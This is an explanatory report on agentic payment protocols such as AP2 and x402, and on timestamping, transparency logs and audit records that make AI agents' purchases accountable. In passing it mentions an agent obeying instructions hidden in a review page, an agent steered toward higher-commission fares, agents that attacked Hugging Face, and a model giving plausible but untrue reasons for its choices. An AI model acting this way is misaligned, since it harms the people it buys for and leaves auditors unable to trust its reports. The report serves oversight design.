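AP2 doesn't move money. It adds signed records, called mandates, to a payment that another system carries out. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines five roles:

- the shopping agent, here the traveller's agent;
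- the merchant, here the airline;
- the merchant's payment processor;
- the credential provider, which holds the traveller's card details, such as a digital wallet;
- the trusted surface, a screen where the traveller reads and approves mandates. It must run on ordinary code, with no language model involved.

A checkout mandate shows the airline what the agent may buy, and a payment mandate shows the companies handling the money what the agent may spend. Each can be open, meaning it sets limits, or closed, meaning it describes one exact purchase.

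Google added purchases made while the person is away in version 0.2. Following the order of messages in AP2's *Flow Examples*, such a purchase would go like this:

1. The traveller asks for one economy ticket on 12 March for less than $400. The agent drafts an open checkout mandate with the cabin and date, and an open payment mandate with the price limit. Both contain the agent's public key, so a thief who copies them can't use them.
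2. The trusted surface displays the limits. The traveller approves them with a fingerprint, the surface signs both mandates, and the traveller goes to bed.
3. The agent puts together an order with the airline, which sends back a signed offer: economy, 12 March, $340.
4. The agent writes closed versions of both mandates for this order. Each includes a hash of the airline's offer, and the agent signs them with its own key.
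5. The agent sends the open and closed payment mandates to the credential provider. The provider checks that $340 is within the limit and returns a payment token, which stands in for the card number.
6. The agent sends the token and both checkout mandates to the airline. The airline checks them against its offer and the traveller's limits, then asks its processor for the money.
7. The processor checks that the token belongs to this order and charges the card. The processor and the airline each return a signed receipt.

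AP2 sets no fee of its own, so the airline would pay its usual card fees. At 2.9% plus 30 cents, those fees would be $10.16, leaving the airline $329.84, though a large airline would negotiate a lower rate.

A business-class ticket for $900 would fail at the fifth step because of the price, and at the sixth because of the cabin. But the cabin check requires a definition of "economy" that software can apply, and AP2 leaves others to define new kinds of limit. If the airline can't decide whether an offer meets a limit, it can return an error that brings the traveller back to approve the exact order.

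The agent should also show each company only the limits that company needs to check, so the airline may never learn that the traveller would have paid almost $400.

AP2 has weaknesses where it relies on the agent or its provider. It forbids the agent to present open mandates for a second order unless the first was rejected, but this rule depends on the restraint of a program that AP2 elsewhere treats as a potential attacker. A credential provider could enforce the rule by remembering which mandates it has already honoured. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026) cites studies that have tested AP2 against reused mandates and simultaneous purchases. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026) warns that weaknesses in the supporting agent protocols can also spread into AP2.

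An agent provider that the other companies trust may sign on the traveller's behalf. If a dispute then arises over the agent's mistake, the provider would be vouching for its own product.

AP2 doesn't yet cover one shopping agent passing a mandate to another. As with Poppy, the traveller's limits would therefore not automatically apply to the order a booking agency later places with the airline.

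### One cent through x402

x402 is designed for purchases that are too small for cards. It takes its name from HTTP status code 402, "Payment Required", a message that the web's designers reserved decades ago and hardly anybody used. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, developed the protocol. Payments are usually in USDC, a stablecoin, which is a digital token that its issuer promises to exchange for a dollar. Transfers take place on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together. The buyer needs a wallet, which is essentially a pair of keys, but no account with the seller.

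Suppose the traveller's agent wants to know whether $340 is a good price, and a data service sells past fares for one cent a request. Under *x402 Specification v2*, the purchase would go as follows:

1. The agent requests the data.
2. The server answers with code 402 and its terms: the amount, the token, the blockchain, the address to pay and a time limit of 60 seconds. The amount is "10000", because USDC counts in millionths of a dollar.
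3. The agent signs an authorisation that names the payer, the recipient, the amount, a start and end time, and a random number that works only once. It then repeats the request with the authorisation attached.
4. The server passes the authorisation to a facilitator, a service that deals with the blockchain. The facilitator checks the signature, the agent's balance, the amount and the times, and does a trial run of the transfer.
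5. The facilitator submits the transfer, and one cent moves from the agent's wallet to the seller's. As Cloudflare notes, the facilitator never holds the money.
6. The server returns the data with a transaction number, which serves as a receipt.

The blockchain charges a fee, called gas, for each transfer. Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, studied x402 on Base, the blockchain that carries most x402 traffic. Their totals imply an average fee of about $0.0026, which the facilitator pays. This is 26% of a one-cent sale, so a facilitator can't keep paying it forever without another source of income. But the fee hardly depends on the size of the payment, so the airline could take $340 for a fee of about a quarter of a cent instead of $10.16.

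x402 records much less than AP2. The signed authorisation has no field for what the agent is buying. A description of the data travels with it but outside the signature, so the blockchain can prove that the agent paid one cent to an address, but not that it paid for fares. The specification also leaves budgets to the buyer's own software. An agent with $50 in its wallet and no other limit can spend all of it, one cent at a time.

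The software is still immature. *Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol* (2026) found 11 vulnerabilities across three software kits and four live services.

The two designs can work together because AP2 accepts any means of payment. A traveller could sign an AP2 mandate for up to $2 of fare data, and the agent could pay for the data through x402.

### What the other schemes do

The remaining schemes mostly do different jobs, although their names make them sound like direct competitors:

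| Job | Scheme | Developed by |
|---|---|---|
| Passing the basket and order details between agent and shop | Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP) | OpenAI and Stripe |
| The same | Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) | Google, Shopify and others |
| Showing a shop that a card network recognises the agent | Trusted Agent Protocol | Visa |
| Giving an agent a card token tied to that agent | Agent Pay | Mastercard |
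| Recording what the user authorised | AP2 | Google |
| The same | Verifiable Intent | Mastercard and Google |
| Moving small sums between programs | x402 | Coinbase |
| The same | Machine Payments Protocol (MPP) | Stripe and Tempo |

Buying one airline ticket could involve several of these protocols. The agent could identify itself to the airline with Visa's protocol, which uses the same kind of signed request as Web Bot Auth, and build the order through UCP. UCP's *AP2 Mandates* describes how the order then carries AP2's records. The checkout mandate must contain the airline's whole signed offer, so the mandate's signature also covers the airline's, and neither side can change the terms without detection.

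PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) predicts that merchants will end up with a stack of protocols rather than a single one. This seems right for protocols that do different jobs. But ACP and UCP overlap, and a shop that wants customers from both ChatGPT and Google may have to support both protocols.

### Visa and Mastercard in four groups

Visa and Mastercard belong to all four of the main groups working on shared rules for agents' payments.

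The FIDO Alliance, an industry association best known for passkeys, has the clearest plan to write a standard. In April, it announced that it would develop specifications for purchases by agents, starting from AP2 and Verifiable Intent, which their developers have donated (FIDO Alliance, 2026). Members from Visa and Mastercard chair the payments group. Members from Amazon, Google and Okta chair a separate group on how agents prove who they are, according to the alliance.

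The x402 Foundation oversees x402, a protocol that already works. The Linux Foundation (2026) launched the x402 Foundation on 14 July with 40 members, after Coinbase handed over the protocol. The 17 top-tier members include Google, Stripe, American Express and both card networks. The x402 Foundation intends the protocol to support cards as well as stablecoins. In April, Bloomberg's *Coinbase, Cloudflare, Stripe Push to Shape Future of AI Money* (2026) had called x402 one of at least two competing standards. Stripe backs x402 and also helped build MPP.

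The Agentic Payments Alliance has produced less so far. Rain (2026), which sells stablecoin payment services, announced it on 18 August with 26 founding members. The members plan to share research, test standards for agents' identity and authority, and lobby regulators, but they have not yet written a charter.

The fourth group borrows its name from banking. Banks must "know your customer", meaning that they check who opens an account, and a "know your agent" check would do something similar for software. On 10 September, Ant International, which connects digital wallets across Asia and elsewhere, began working with Visa and Mastercard on making such checks work across their networks. Business Wire's *Ant International, Mastercard and Visa Initiate Collaboration on Know-Your-Agent Interoperability* (2026) describes three strands of work:

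- linking every agent to a verified operator, cardholder or business;
- testing agents against shared requirements for security and behaviour;
- monitoring their transactions afterwards.

This would help an airline more than a valid signature alone, because somebody would have checked the company behind the agent. But each network will keep its own checks and decisions, and the three companies have agreed only to "explore opportunities to work towards common principles". Visa would therefore not have to approve an agent that passed Mastercard's checks. The work starts with payments in Singapore and builds on a framework from the country's financial regulator, according to The Next Web's *Visa, Mastercard and Ant International team up on ID checks*.

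### How much agents actually pay

In their announcements, Rain and the "know your agent" partners both cite a projection of $3 trillion to $5 trillion in commerce through agents by 2030, but they don't report how much agents buy with cards now. Announcements by Visa and Mastercard are evidence of preparation rather than use. In April, Visa (2026) launched a programme in Asia for issuers to test agents' purchases in a controlled setting. In June, Mastercard (2026) announced a service for payments between machines, with more than 30 supporters.

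x402 is easier to measure because its payments appear on public blockchains, but the totals are misleading. OSS Korea's *x402 Open Payments. Open Governance* (2026) gives 75.41 million transactions worth $24.24 million in 30 days. By contrast, Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* found only about $15.0 million in adjusted volume since the protocol's launch in May 2025, spread over 109.6 million transactions. Vaughn, in *The $0.14 reality of agent commerce*, dates that count to 21 April 2026. By August, the adjusted total had reached $19 million, and about 4,000 wallets accounted for roughly 90% of it, according to The Defiant's *Visa's Sheffield Pegs Adjusted x402 Volume at $19M*.

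The figures need adjusting because anyone can pay themselves. Ling and colleagues examined 136.7 million payments on Base, worth $44.1 million, between September 2025 and June 2026. They traced where each payer's money came from and where the recipient sent it. They reasoned that if the money returned to where it started, no outsider had bought anything.

Ling and colleagues classed 21.2% of the payments as fictitious. Nearly all of these came from three wallets that paid themselves about 27 million times and then stopped within two seconds of each other one night in November. Another 63.8% went between linked wallets. In the largest such network, a single source funded 337 wallets with $40 or $50 at a time. Those wallets made 31.6 million payments to one address, which sent 98% of its income back to the source. The researchers don't count this as independent trade, but they don't claim that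 all of it is fraud either, since a company that manages wallets for many customers could produce a similar pattern.

Real business therefore amounts to at least $187,861, which went from apparently unrelated buyers to services in x402's main public catalogue. It could be as much as $20.3 million, and Visa's estimate falls within that range. The catalogue's 25,163 listings for Base lead to only 811 recipients, of whom 249 had ever earned at least $10. Reproducing all 136.7 million payments would cost about $356,000 in gas, which the facilitators would pay.

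CryptoSlate reports that adjusted volume fell 77% from a peak of $5.15 million in November 2025. MPP's volume is smaller still, at about $25,000 over 115,000 transactions in its first few weeks, or roughly 22 cents each, according to Visa.

### When the agent buys the wrong thing

Suppose the agent misreads "3/4" and buys a $340 ticket for 4 March instead of 3 April. Who loses the money depends on how the agent paid and on exactly what went wrong:

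| What went wrong | Card | Stablecoin |
|---|---|---|
| A thief used the card or key | Usually the airline or the issuer | Usually the traveller |
| The airline issued a different ticket from the one ordered | The airline, after a chargeback | The traveller, unless the airline refunds or a court orders it to |
| The agent ordered the wrong date | Usually the traveller | The traveller |

American law caps a cardholder's loss from unauthorised use of a credit card at $50, and card networks usually waive even that. But use is unauthorised only if the person who used the card had no authority, including authority that the cardholder only appeared to give. A traveller who asked an agent to book a flight gave it some authority, so a booking for the wrong date probably doesn't count as unauthorised. Debit card rules are harsher. A customer who gives someone else access to the account is generally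 responsible for what that person does with it until the customer tells the bank to stop them. How courts would apply these rules to software is uncertain.

The traveller might still tell the issuer, honestly or not, that they never made the purchase. In an online sale, the seller usually bears the loss from fraud unless the issuer confirmed the cardholder's identity at the time, for example with a code sent to a phone. An airline that sells to agents without such a check could lose the $340 and the seat, so it has a strong reason to want a signed mandate.

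AP2's mandates and receipts would show what the traveller approved and what the airline offered. If the traveller's mandate said April, the airline should have refused the March order. If the agent wrote March into the mandate and the traveller approved it, the record would support the airline's case. But AP2 leaves others to resolve disputes, so a card network must still decide whether a mandate settles the matter.

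A stablecoin payment has no issuer who can reverse it, so only the seller can send the money back. This matters little for a one-cent purchase of fare data, where a dispute would cost far more than the loss, but it makes a $340 mistake much worse.

Consumer law applies to the seller however the customer pays, but it offers limited help with an agent's mistakes. The EU gives consumers 14 days to withdraw from most online purchases, but not from plane tickets. Airlines selling in the United States must either hold a fare or allow free cancellation for 24 hours, if the customer books at least a week before departure. This could help a traveller who notices the next morning that the agent booked the wrong date. The rule doesn't apply to travel agencies, which is a good reason for an AI agent to book directly with the airline.

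Otherwise the traveller will probably have to honour the contract. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which every American state except New York has adopted, allows software to make binding contracts even if no person reviews them. It also lets people undo some mistakes they make when dealing with a company's software, but probably not mistakes made by their own agents. Companies are responsible for their software too. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website's chatbot had misinformed about a discount.

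The traveller could seek compensation from the agent provider, but the provider's terms of service may limit what it owes, and courts have hardly begun to consider such claims. A provider that promised to cover its agent's mistakes would solve the problem for its customers without a shared protocol. Regulators haven't settled who is liable. Bacudo (2026), in *Asia payments group launches AI commerce working group*, reports on a year-long effort to draft policy recommendations for six Asia-Pacific markets, where rules on liability and trust are becoming more fragmented.

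### Who can insist on shared rules

Commercial pressure for shared rules is probably stronger in payment than in identity or discovery. An airline loses money every time it wrongly accepts a disputed purchase. Issuers can decline a charge, and card networks can add requirements to the contracts that banks and merchants already follow, while people harmed by an anonymous agent have no such power over its provider.

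The pressure comes mostly from expected payment volumes, since the measured volumes are tiny. It also need not produce a single system. Visa and Mastercard could both require proof that the customer authorised an agent but define that proof differently, as long as shops find it worthwhile to support both. Their work on common formats through FIDO makes this less likely, but the decision to keep separate "know your agent" checks suggests the systems may still diverge. Payment rules also apply only to agents that make payments, so they would not have covered the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, which weren't buying anything.

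Sellers may also press for payment methods that don't favour the buyer. An airline that takes stablecoins could save about $10 on a $340 ticket and would no longer face chargebacks, which let buyers reverse disputed card payments. The airline might offer the traveller's agent $5 off to pay that way, and an agent told to find the cheapest flight would probably accept.

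## Provenance and timestamps

A signed mandate can settle an argument over a ticket only if both sides agree on when the traveller signed it and accept that nobody has replaced it since. Trusted timestamping proves that a piece of data existed by a given time. Provenance is the history of where something came from and what changed it. For the ticket, this history would start with the traveller's request and include every agent that reworded it.

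Provenance and timestamps matter more when agents work faster than people can check. If someone at a booking agency needs five minutes to review a booking, they can review about 100 in a working day, and an agent could make that many in a few minutes. Most bookings would go through unread, and people would check those only after a complaint. By then each company involved would know which version of events suits it, so the reviewer needs records that nobody could have changed since the booking was made.

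Short-lived credentials add to the problem. Suppose a sub-agent signs an order with a credential that expires in ten seconds. The airline can check the signature at the time, but three weeks later it can't tell it from one that a thief has since made with the old key. A timestamp issued on the day of the sale would distinguish the two.

### A timestamp authority

An agent can write the time into its own records, but it can write any time it likes. A timestamp authority is an outside service that vouches for the time. The usual protocol, RFC 3161, comes from Adams, Cain and colleagues (2001), in *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)*, and works like this:

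1. The agent hashes the order and sends the hash to the authority, usually with a large random number.
2. The authority checks that the hash has the right length. It never sees the order, and it leaves the agent's name out of its answer.
3. The authority adds the time and a serial number, signs the result with a key that it uses for nothing else, and sends back this token.
4. The agent checks the signature, the hash and the random number, which stops anyone from passing off an old token as a new one.
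5. In a dispute, anyone who has the order can hash it again and compare the result with the token.

The token proves that the order existed by that time, though the order could be much older. It also doesn't prove that there was only one order. An airline could get tokens for an economy offer and a business-class offer on the same morning, and later produce whichever suited it.

Clock accuracy also limits what timestamps can prove. If two authorities are each accurate to within a second, tokens dated 1.5 seconds apart can't show which request came first, because the gap has to exceed the two errors combined. This could matter if two agents claim the last seat. And if a dishonest authority signs a token with last month's date, nothing in the protocol reveals it.

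### Hash chains and Merkle trees

A hash chain makes backdating harder because each entry in the list includes the hash of the entry before it. If the agency changes entry 5, that entry's hash no longer matches the copy in entry 6. Correcting entry 6 would make entry 7 wrong, and so on to the end of the list. Someone who controls the whole list can recompute all of it, so somebody outside has to hold a copy of a recent hash. Starting in 1995, the timestamping company Surety printed one every week in the classified section of the New York Times.

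Long chains are slow to check. To connect an entry in the middle of a billion-entry chain to the latest hash, a checker needs the hashes of the 500 million entries that follow it, which total 16 gigabytes at 32 bytes each.

A Merkle tree arranges the hashes so that a much shorter proof is enough. With eight bookings, A to H, it works as follows:

1. The log's operator hashes each booking, which gives eight hashes.
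2. The operator hashes these in pairs, A with B, C with D and so on, which gives four.
3. Pairing again gives two hashes, one covering A to D and the other E to H.
4. Hashing those two together gives the root, which the operator signs. A change to any booking would change the root.

To prove that booking F is in the log, the operator supplies three hashes: the one for E, the one for G and H together, and the one for A to D. The checker hashes F and combines the result with each of the three in turn. If the final hash equals the signed root, F was in the tree.

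Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof. For a log of about a billion (2³⁰) entries, the proof is 30 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 960 bytes, which is less than a page of plain text.

Laurie's *Certificate Transparency* explains that a similar list of hashes can link yesterday's root to today's and prove that the operator has only added entries. Nobody would need to trust a timestamp authority that logged all its tokens this way, because a backdated token would be missing from the part of the log whose root other people already held. A dishonest operator could still keep two trees and show one to the traveller and the other to the airline. If the traveller and the airline compare signed roots, however, the operator's signatures will prove the fraud.

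### DigiNotar and Certificate Transparency

Merkle trees became part of everyday browsing after a break-in at DigiNotar, a Dutch company that issued website certificates. In *Black Tulip*, the report of the official investigation, Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues (2012) dated the intruder's first entry to 17 June 2011 and the first false certificate to 10 July. For weeks, attackers used a false certificate for Google's sites to intercept the connections of roughly 300,000 people, almost all in Iran.

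The victims' browsers mostly gave no warning, because they trusted several hundred certificate companies and accepted a certificate from any of them for any site. DigiNotar detected the break-in on 19 July, revoked the false certificates it knew about and believed it had contained the problem. The Google certificate became public only on 28 August. Hoogstraaten and colleagues identified 531 false certificates. They couldn't rule out more, even where the logs had no suspicious entries, because DigiNotar had kept the logs on the same servers that the intruder controlled, and the intruder had tampered with them.

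DigiNotar was bankrupt by late September. The Dutch government had used its certificates too, and Laurie notes that revoking them stopped people in the Netherlands from buying and selling cars and clearing customs electronically.

Laurie and others at Google responded with Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for certificates. A website's owner can watch the logs for certificates they didn't request, and browsers can refuse any certificate that isn't logged. The first specification, the IETF's *Certificate Transparency*, calls the logs "untrusted" because anyone can check them. Logging a certificate doesn't verify that it is genuine, so a false one still works until somebody notices it. But an attacker has to put the false certificate in a public log before browsers that require logging will accept it.

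Browsers could require this only after a compromise. Laurie's team first wanted every certificate to carry a full Merkle proof. But a log keeps copies in several places, and these have to agree on the order of entries before the log can produce a proof. During an outage that might take hours or days, and the certificate companies found the delay unacceptable. The logs therefore return a signed timestamp almost at once, as a promise to add the certificate within a fixed period. The certificate company puts the timestamp inside the certificate, so websites need no new software and browsers needn't contact anyone else before loading a page.

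Google could then tighten the rule in stages. It planned to start with one premium class of certificates in January 2015, and Google Chrome's *Certificate Transparency* page says the browser now requires logging for every publicly trusted certificate issued after 30 April 2018. Firefox began enforcing a similar rule on desktop computers in February 2025 (Keeler, 2025, *Certificate Transparency is now enforced in Firefox on desktop platforms*). Certificate companies had little choice but to comply, since few websites would pay for a certificate that Chrome rejects.

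A timestamp is a log's promise to record a certificate, not proof that it has done so, so Google Chrome requires more than one. The *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy* typically requires timestamps from two logs for a certificate that lasts up to 180 days, and from three for a longer-lived one. The timestamps must come from at least two different operators, so a single corrupt operator can't hide a certificate.

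Running the logs is hard. Feisty Duck's *Waiting for Static CT Logs* reports that five organisations operate the logs that hold most of the world's certificates, and that many logs contain more than two billion. A million agents that each logged 100 actions a day would produce two billion entries in 20 days. *Merkle Tree Certificates*, an IETF draft by Westerbaan, Valenta and Valsorda (2026), would reduce the overhead by building public logging into the certificate itself. Google (2026) is developing this approach for Chrome because signatures that resist quantum computers take up much more space than today's.

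### Signed statements of any kind

Certificates are one kind of signed statement, and Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues (2026) extend the same idea to all the others in *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*. Their architecture, called SCITT, became an IETF standards-track document in June, so it is much further along than most of the proposals for agents. They designed it with software in mind. If an agent wrote part of a program, for example, its provider could sign a statement identifying the agent, and a human reviewer could sign another saying she had approved the change.

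The issuer signs a statement and sends it to a transparency service. The service checks the signature, applies its own admission rules, adds the statement to its log and returns a receipt. Anyone with the service's public key can check the receipt offline. *CBOR Object Signing and Encryption (COSE) Receipts*, by Steele, Birkholz and colleagues, defines the format of the receipts, which can contain Merkle proofs. Certificate logs can return a promise to add an entry later, but a SCITT service has to add the statement before it releases the receipt. If an airline required a receipt before issuing a ticket, the traveller's agent might therefore have to wait for the statement to be logged.

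The service must also log its admission rules, so that an auditor can check whether it followed them. An issuer with a large or confidential statement can register just a hash of it. Issuers can also register one statement with several services, so that nobody has to rely on a single operator. Each relying party decides which services to trust, though, so the airline and the booking agency would need to trust at least one in common.

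Kühlewind and Birkholz propose using SCITT for the records that agents leave. Somebody would first have to decide which agents may register statements and in what form. Deciding what the records should contain and who should keep them is a matter of accountability.

### Which software made the statement

A receipt shows that the airline's record existed when the service logged it, but not what produced the record. Remote attestation can help show what did. In a common design, a chip in the airline's server hashes each program as the machine loads it. A verifier, which may belong to another company, sends a random number, and the chip signs the hashes together with that number to show that the answer is fresh. The verifier then compares the hashes with a list of approved software. Kühlewind and Birkholz would attach the result to the agent's record as evidence of what was running and how it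 was configured.

People use the word "attestation" loosely. Birkholz and colleagues quote one official definition that involves signed measurements from hardware and another that covers any formal statement that something meets a set of requirements. Kühlewind and Birkholz accept anything from an agent's own signed statement to evidence from a chip. An airline that receives an "attested" record would need to ask which kind of attestation it has.

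Even hardware attestation only identifies software; it doesn't show that the software behaved well. If the traveller's agent follows instructions hidden in a page of reviews, its program still has the same hash as the day before. If the agent sends its questions to a model on another company's servers, a chip in the agent's machine measures only the program that sends them.

### Pictures and documents

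The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose founders include Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC, publishes a standard for the provenance of images, video, audio and documents. Each file carries a signed manifest listing the tool that made the file, later edits and a hash of the content. The standard would suit a PDF itinerary or a hotel picture that an agent generates for an advertisement. It adds little to the booking itself, since the agent can already sign its messages to the airline.

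The manifest is usually stored inside the file, and many websites discard it when they compress an upload, so a missing manifest is not evidence that a person made the content. In October 2025 the Washington Post uploaded a video made with OpenAI's Sora, with its provenance data, to eight social platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video wasn't real, and it put the notice in the description. An invisible watermark can help someone find a lost manifest in an online repository, as long as the watermark survives. Provenance is even harder to preserve for text, because anyone who copies a paragraph into an email leaves the manifest behind.

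### False, missing and revealing entries

If the airline's agent signs a false statement that the traveller accepted business class, the signature, timestamp and receipt will all still be valid. As Birkholz and colleagues acknowledge, registration proves only that the issuer made the statement. It does stop the airline from changing its account later, and the traveller's agent may have registered a request for economy that contradicts the airline's statement.

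A service may log statements in a different order than their issuers signed them, so the order of entries can also be misleading. If someone steals the service's signing key, the service can roll its log back to a point before the theft, but anyone who registered a legitimate statement after that point will need a new receipt.

Issuers can also leave out anything that embarrasses them. Birkholz and colleagues advise relying parties to reject any statement if they can't find a receipt for it from a service they trust. This rule works well for certificates, which are useless until a browser accepts them, and it could work for ticket orders. It fails for events that nobody has to show to anyone. The booking agency, for example, needs no receipt to take a commission on a more expensive fare. Kühlewind and Birkholz concede that their design can't handle a service that refuses to record events,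 or operators who all collude.

Complete logs, by contrast, can reveal too much. Certificate logs publish domain names, so a company that gets a certificate for an unannounced product's website can reveal the product early. Google Chrome's *Certificate Transparency* guidance suggests using certificates that disclose less of the domain, or private certificates that only the company's own members trust.

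Hashing a booking doesn't necessarily keep it secret. With four cabins, 365 dates and 10,000 possible whole-dollar prices, there are only 14.6 million combinations, and an ordinary computer can hash them all in under a minute and find the match. Adding a secret random number to each booking before hashing it prevents this. Even then, as Kühlewind and Birkholz point out, the entry reveals that an interaction took place at a particular time, and a competitor could count an airline's entries to estimate its sales.

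The airline could instead combine a day's bookings into its own Merkle tree and register only the root. This would hide how many tickets it sold. But the public log would then date each booking only to the nearest day, which is too coarse to settle whether the traveller withdrew the agent's authority before or after the agent paid.

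## Accountability records

Timestamps and public logs protect a record once someone has written it. To get a refund, the traveller with the unwanted business-class ticket also needs the companies involved to have recorded the right information. The booking agency and the airline almost certainly keep logs already, but for their own engineers' use.

### Logs and evidence

A debugging log helps a company find faults in its own software. Engineers choose what it records, often log only a sample of requests to save money, and may delete the log after a few weeks. They can usually edit it too. These practices cause little trouble as long as only the company's own staff read the log.

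An audit record is an entry, made by one party to an interaction, that lets others reconstruct what happened. They may distrust the party that wrote it, so nobody should be able to change it once a dispute begins. It must show who acted, for whom and with what permission. Outsiders must also be able to match it with other companies' records of the same interaction, which is hard if, for example, a travel agency calls a booking "job 7731" and the airline calls it "request c09f".

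Suppose the traveller's agent failed to pass on the word "cheap", and its provider later adds the word to the agent's record of what it sent. If the provider controls the agent's signing key, the altered record will have a valid signature. Only a copy outside the provider's control could expose the change. Kühlewind and Birkholz therefore argue that an agent's record of its own actions can be useful to its operator but can't prove anything to a third party. The agent's own explanation is even weaker evidence. A language model asked why it chose a fare will produce a plausible reason, which may not be the real one.

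### Kühlewind and Birkholz's design

In the architecture that Kühlewind and Birkholz propose, each party records its own behaviour, and no central observer watches the whole chain. A service such as the airline's ticketing system records each request as it arrived, whatever the agent says it sent. There are four types of record:

- an interaction record contains what people and agents said to each other, including prompts, approvals and refusals;
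- a delegation record shows who passed authority to whom, and with what limits;
- an action record describes something an agent did to another system, such as placing an order;
- an authorisation transition record shows a change in what an agent may do, such as a new approval or a revocation.

The authorisation records, arranged in chronological order, show what the agent was allowed to do at any moment. This matters when permissions change during a task, for example when a traveller first lets an agent search and later approves a purchase.

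Every request in the chain carries the same trace identifier, either in a web header or inside an access token, and each party copies it into its records. Each record also identifies the event that led to it, so an auditor can put the events in order even if the companies' clocks are not synchronized.

A separate auditing service puts the records into a common form, signs them and stores them. It registers the important ones with a transparency log and may attach an attestation of the software that was running. Kühlewind and Birkholz treat the agent as untrusted and the store as only partly trusted, because the services' own records can contradict what it holds.

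They are less consistent about how separate the store must be. They require an independent auditing service, but also let each agent run its own store and send copies of its records to the store of the agent it is dealing with. Swapping copies works well between two parties, since neither can later alter its records without the other being able to notice. In the flight example, however, the airline would send its copy to the agency, which might have something to hide.

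The design is for investigating afterwards and does not cover stopping a bad booking in progress. The field names in the sample records are still placeholders.

### Who booked business class?

Suppose the traveller set no price limit and all three companies kept records. In plain words, they might look like this, with the same trace identifier on every line:

| Time | Written by | Type | Contents |
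|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | Traveller's app | Interaction | The traveller typed "Book me a cheap flight on 12 March" |
| 10:00:20 | Traveller's app | Authorisation transition | The traveller allowed the agent, which could previously only search, to buy one ticket |
| 10:00:24 | Traveller's agent | Delegation | The agency's agent may buy one ticket for 12 March, and the traveller wants a cheap one |
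| 10:00:25 | Agency | Interaction | The agency received that request, including the word "cheap" |
| 10:00:29 | Airline | Interaction | The airline offered the agency economy for $340, or business class without cancellation for $900 |
| 10:00:31 | Agency's agent | Action | The agent ordered business class |
| 10:00:32 | Airline | Action | The airline received an order for business class and issued the ticket |

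An auditor finds the fault by following the request from party to party until one sends something that doesn't match what it received. The traveller's agent did its job, because it passed the word "cheap" on to the agency. The airline offered an economy seat and then issued the ticket the agency ordered. The fault lies with the agency's agent, which received a $340 fare and chose the $900 one.

The airline's record of its two offers shows who was at fault. Without it, the agency could say that business class was all the airline had left. If that were true, blame would be harder to assign, because the agency's agent should probably have asked before spending $900, but the traveller's agent had also set no maximum price when it authorised the purchase.

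Even the full set doesn't show why the agency's agent chose business class. The agent may have misread a field or followed an instruction to prefer fares with a higher commission. The traveller doesn't need to know this to ask the agency for a refund, but a regulator investigating the agency would need to.

### With one record missing or false

If the agency deletes all its records, the other two companies' records still show that the fault was the agency's. The traveller's agent requested a cheap ticket, and the airline offered a cheaper ticket but received an order for an expensive one. The agency could claim that the request never arrived, but its order to the airline includes the trace identifier that came with that request. However, no evidence of the agency's reasons remains.

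The agency might instead alter its copy of the request to remove "cheap". If the traveller's agent signed the message, the altered copy fails the signature check, and the agency can't produce a valid signature for it. If the agent didn't sign it, the auditor has two conflicting accounts and must look for a copy that somebody registered before the dispute.

Losing the airline's record of its offers does far more damage. The remaining records show that the traveller asked for a cheap ticket and that the agency ordered business class, but not whether the airline had offered the agency anything cheaper. The auditor could look for other customers who bought economy seats on the same flight that morning, but only the airline is likely to know about them.

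A false record from the airline would be worse. If the airline and the agency both say that no economy seats were left, the traveller's agent can't contradict them, because it never saw the offers. The design fails in this case even though only two of the three companies collude. The agency could reduce this risk by passing the airline's signed offers to the traveller's agent before buying, although it might not want its customers to see them.

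### Recording what a person changed

If an agency employee had reviewed the booking, the traveller would also want to know what that person did. The Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP) records such decisions in more detail. The Agentic AI Foundation's October 2026 post *Notation for the Human-Agent Symphony* describes CHAP as an open proposal that can run as an MCP server.

In CHAP, people and agents join a shared workspace, where a coordinator adds every accepted message to a log. A reviewer can approve, reject, override, abstain or escalate. In the post's example, Alice asks an agent to draft a reply to a support ticket, then edits the draft's opening line. CHAP stores the exact edit and her reason, "Too apologetic for a routine update". An ordinary approval log would probably contain only the final text and her name. The agency could use such records to find out what its staff correct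 in the agent's work and how often.

CHAP's seven compulsory functions cover only joining and leaving the workspace, reading its rules, handling tasks and reading the log. The review actions, signatures, a hash-chained log and registration with an outside transparency log are all optional extensions. If a workspace uses only the compulsory functions, an outsider has to trust the coordinator. That may be fine inside one company, but the agency and the airline would have to agree on who runs the coordinator.

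The two designs could work together. An agency could use CHAP internally and register the reviewer's decision under the booking's trace identifier, so the traveller could later learn that a person had approved the $900 fare.

### AUDIT at the IETF

Companies can match their records only if they write them in compatible formats, so Kühlewind and Birkholz took the idea to the IETF. In *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, Kühlewind (2026) requested a session at the July meeting to discuss forming a working group, and expected about 100 people. The IETF declined the request on 6 July, and its history of the request (2026) gives no reason, but it scheduled a session that month on how agents find each other.

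AUDIT got its session at the IETF's San Francisco meeting, which ran from 14 to 20 November. The agenda excluded presentations of particular solutions and set aside half an hour to discuss what the group should cover. One item was the difference between logging and auditing. Such a session can't create a working group by itself, because the IETF's leadership has to approve a charter. By early December, no decision to approve one had been widely reported.

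The charter that Kühlewind and Birkholz circulated in May would have the group define record formats and ways to pass along the trace identifier. It excludes auditing policies and compliance frameworks, so even if the group succeeded, others would have to decide who must keep records, for how long, and who may read them.

Kieran Sweeney, an engineer building a tool for delegating credentials, objected on the mailing list that many shops don't use OAuth. An agent may have only a session cookie, the small file that keeps a customer logged in, and the shop may not know that an agent is involved. Perplexity's assistant works much like this on Amazon. Kühlewind replied that the design should also work with other login methods. The agent could put the trace identifier in a web header instead of a token, but the shop would still have to record it.

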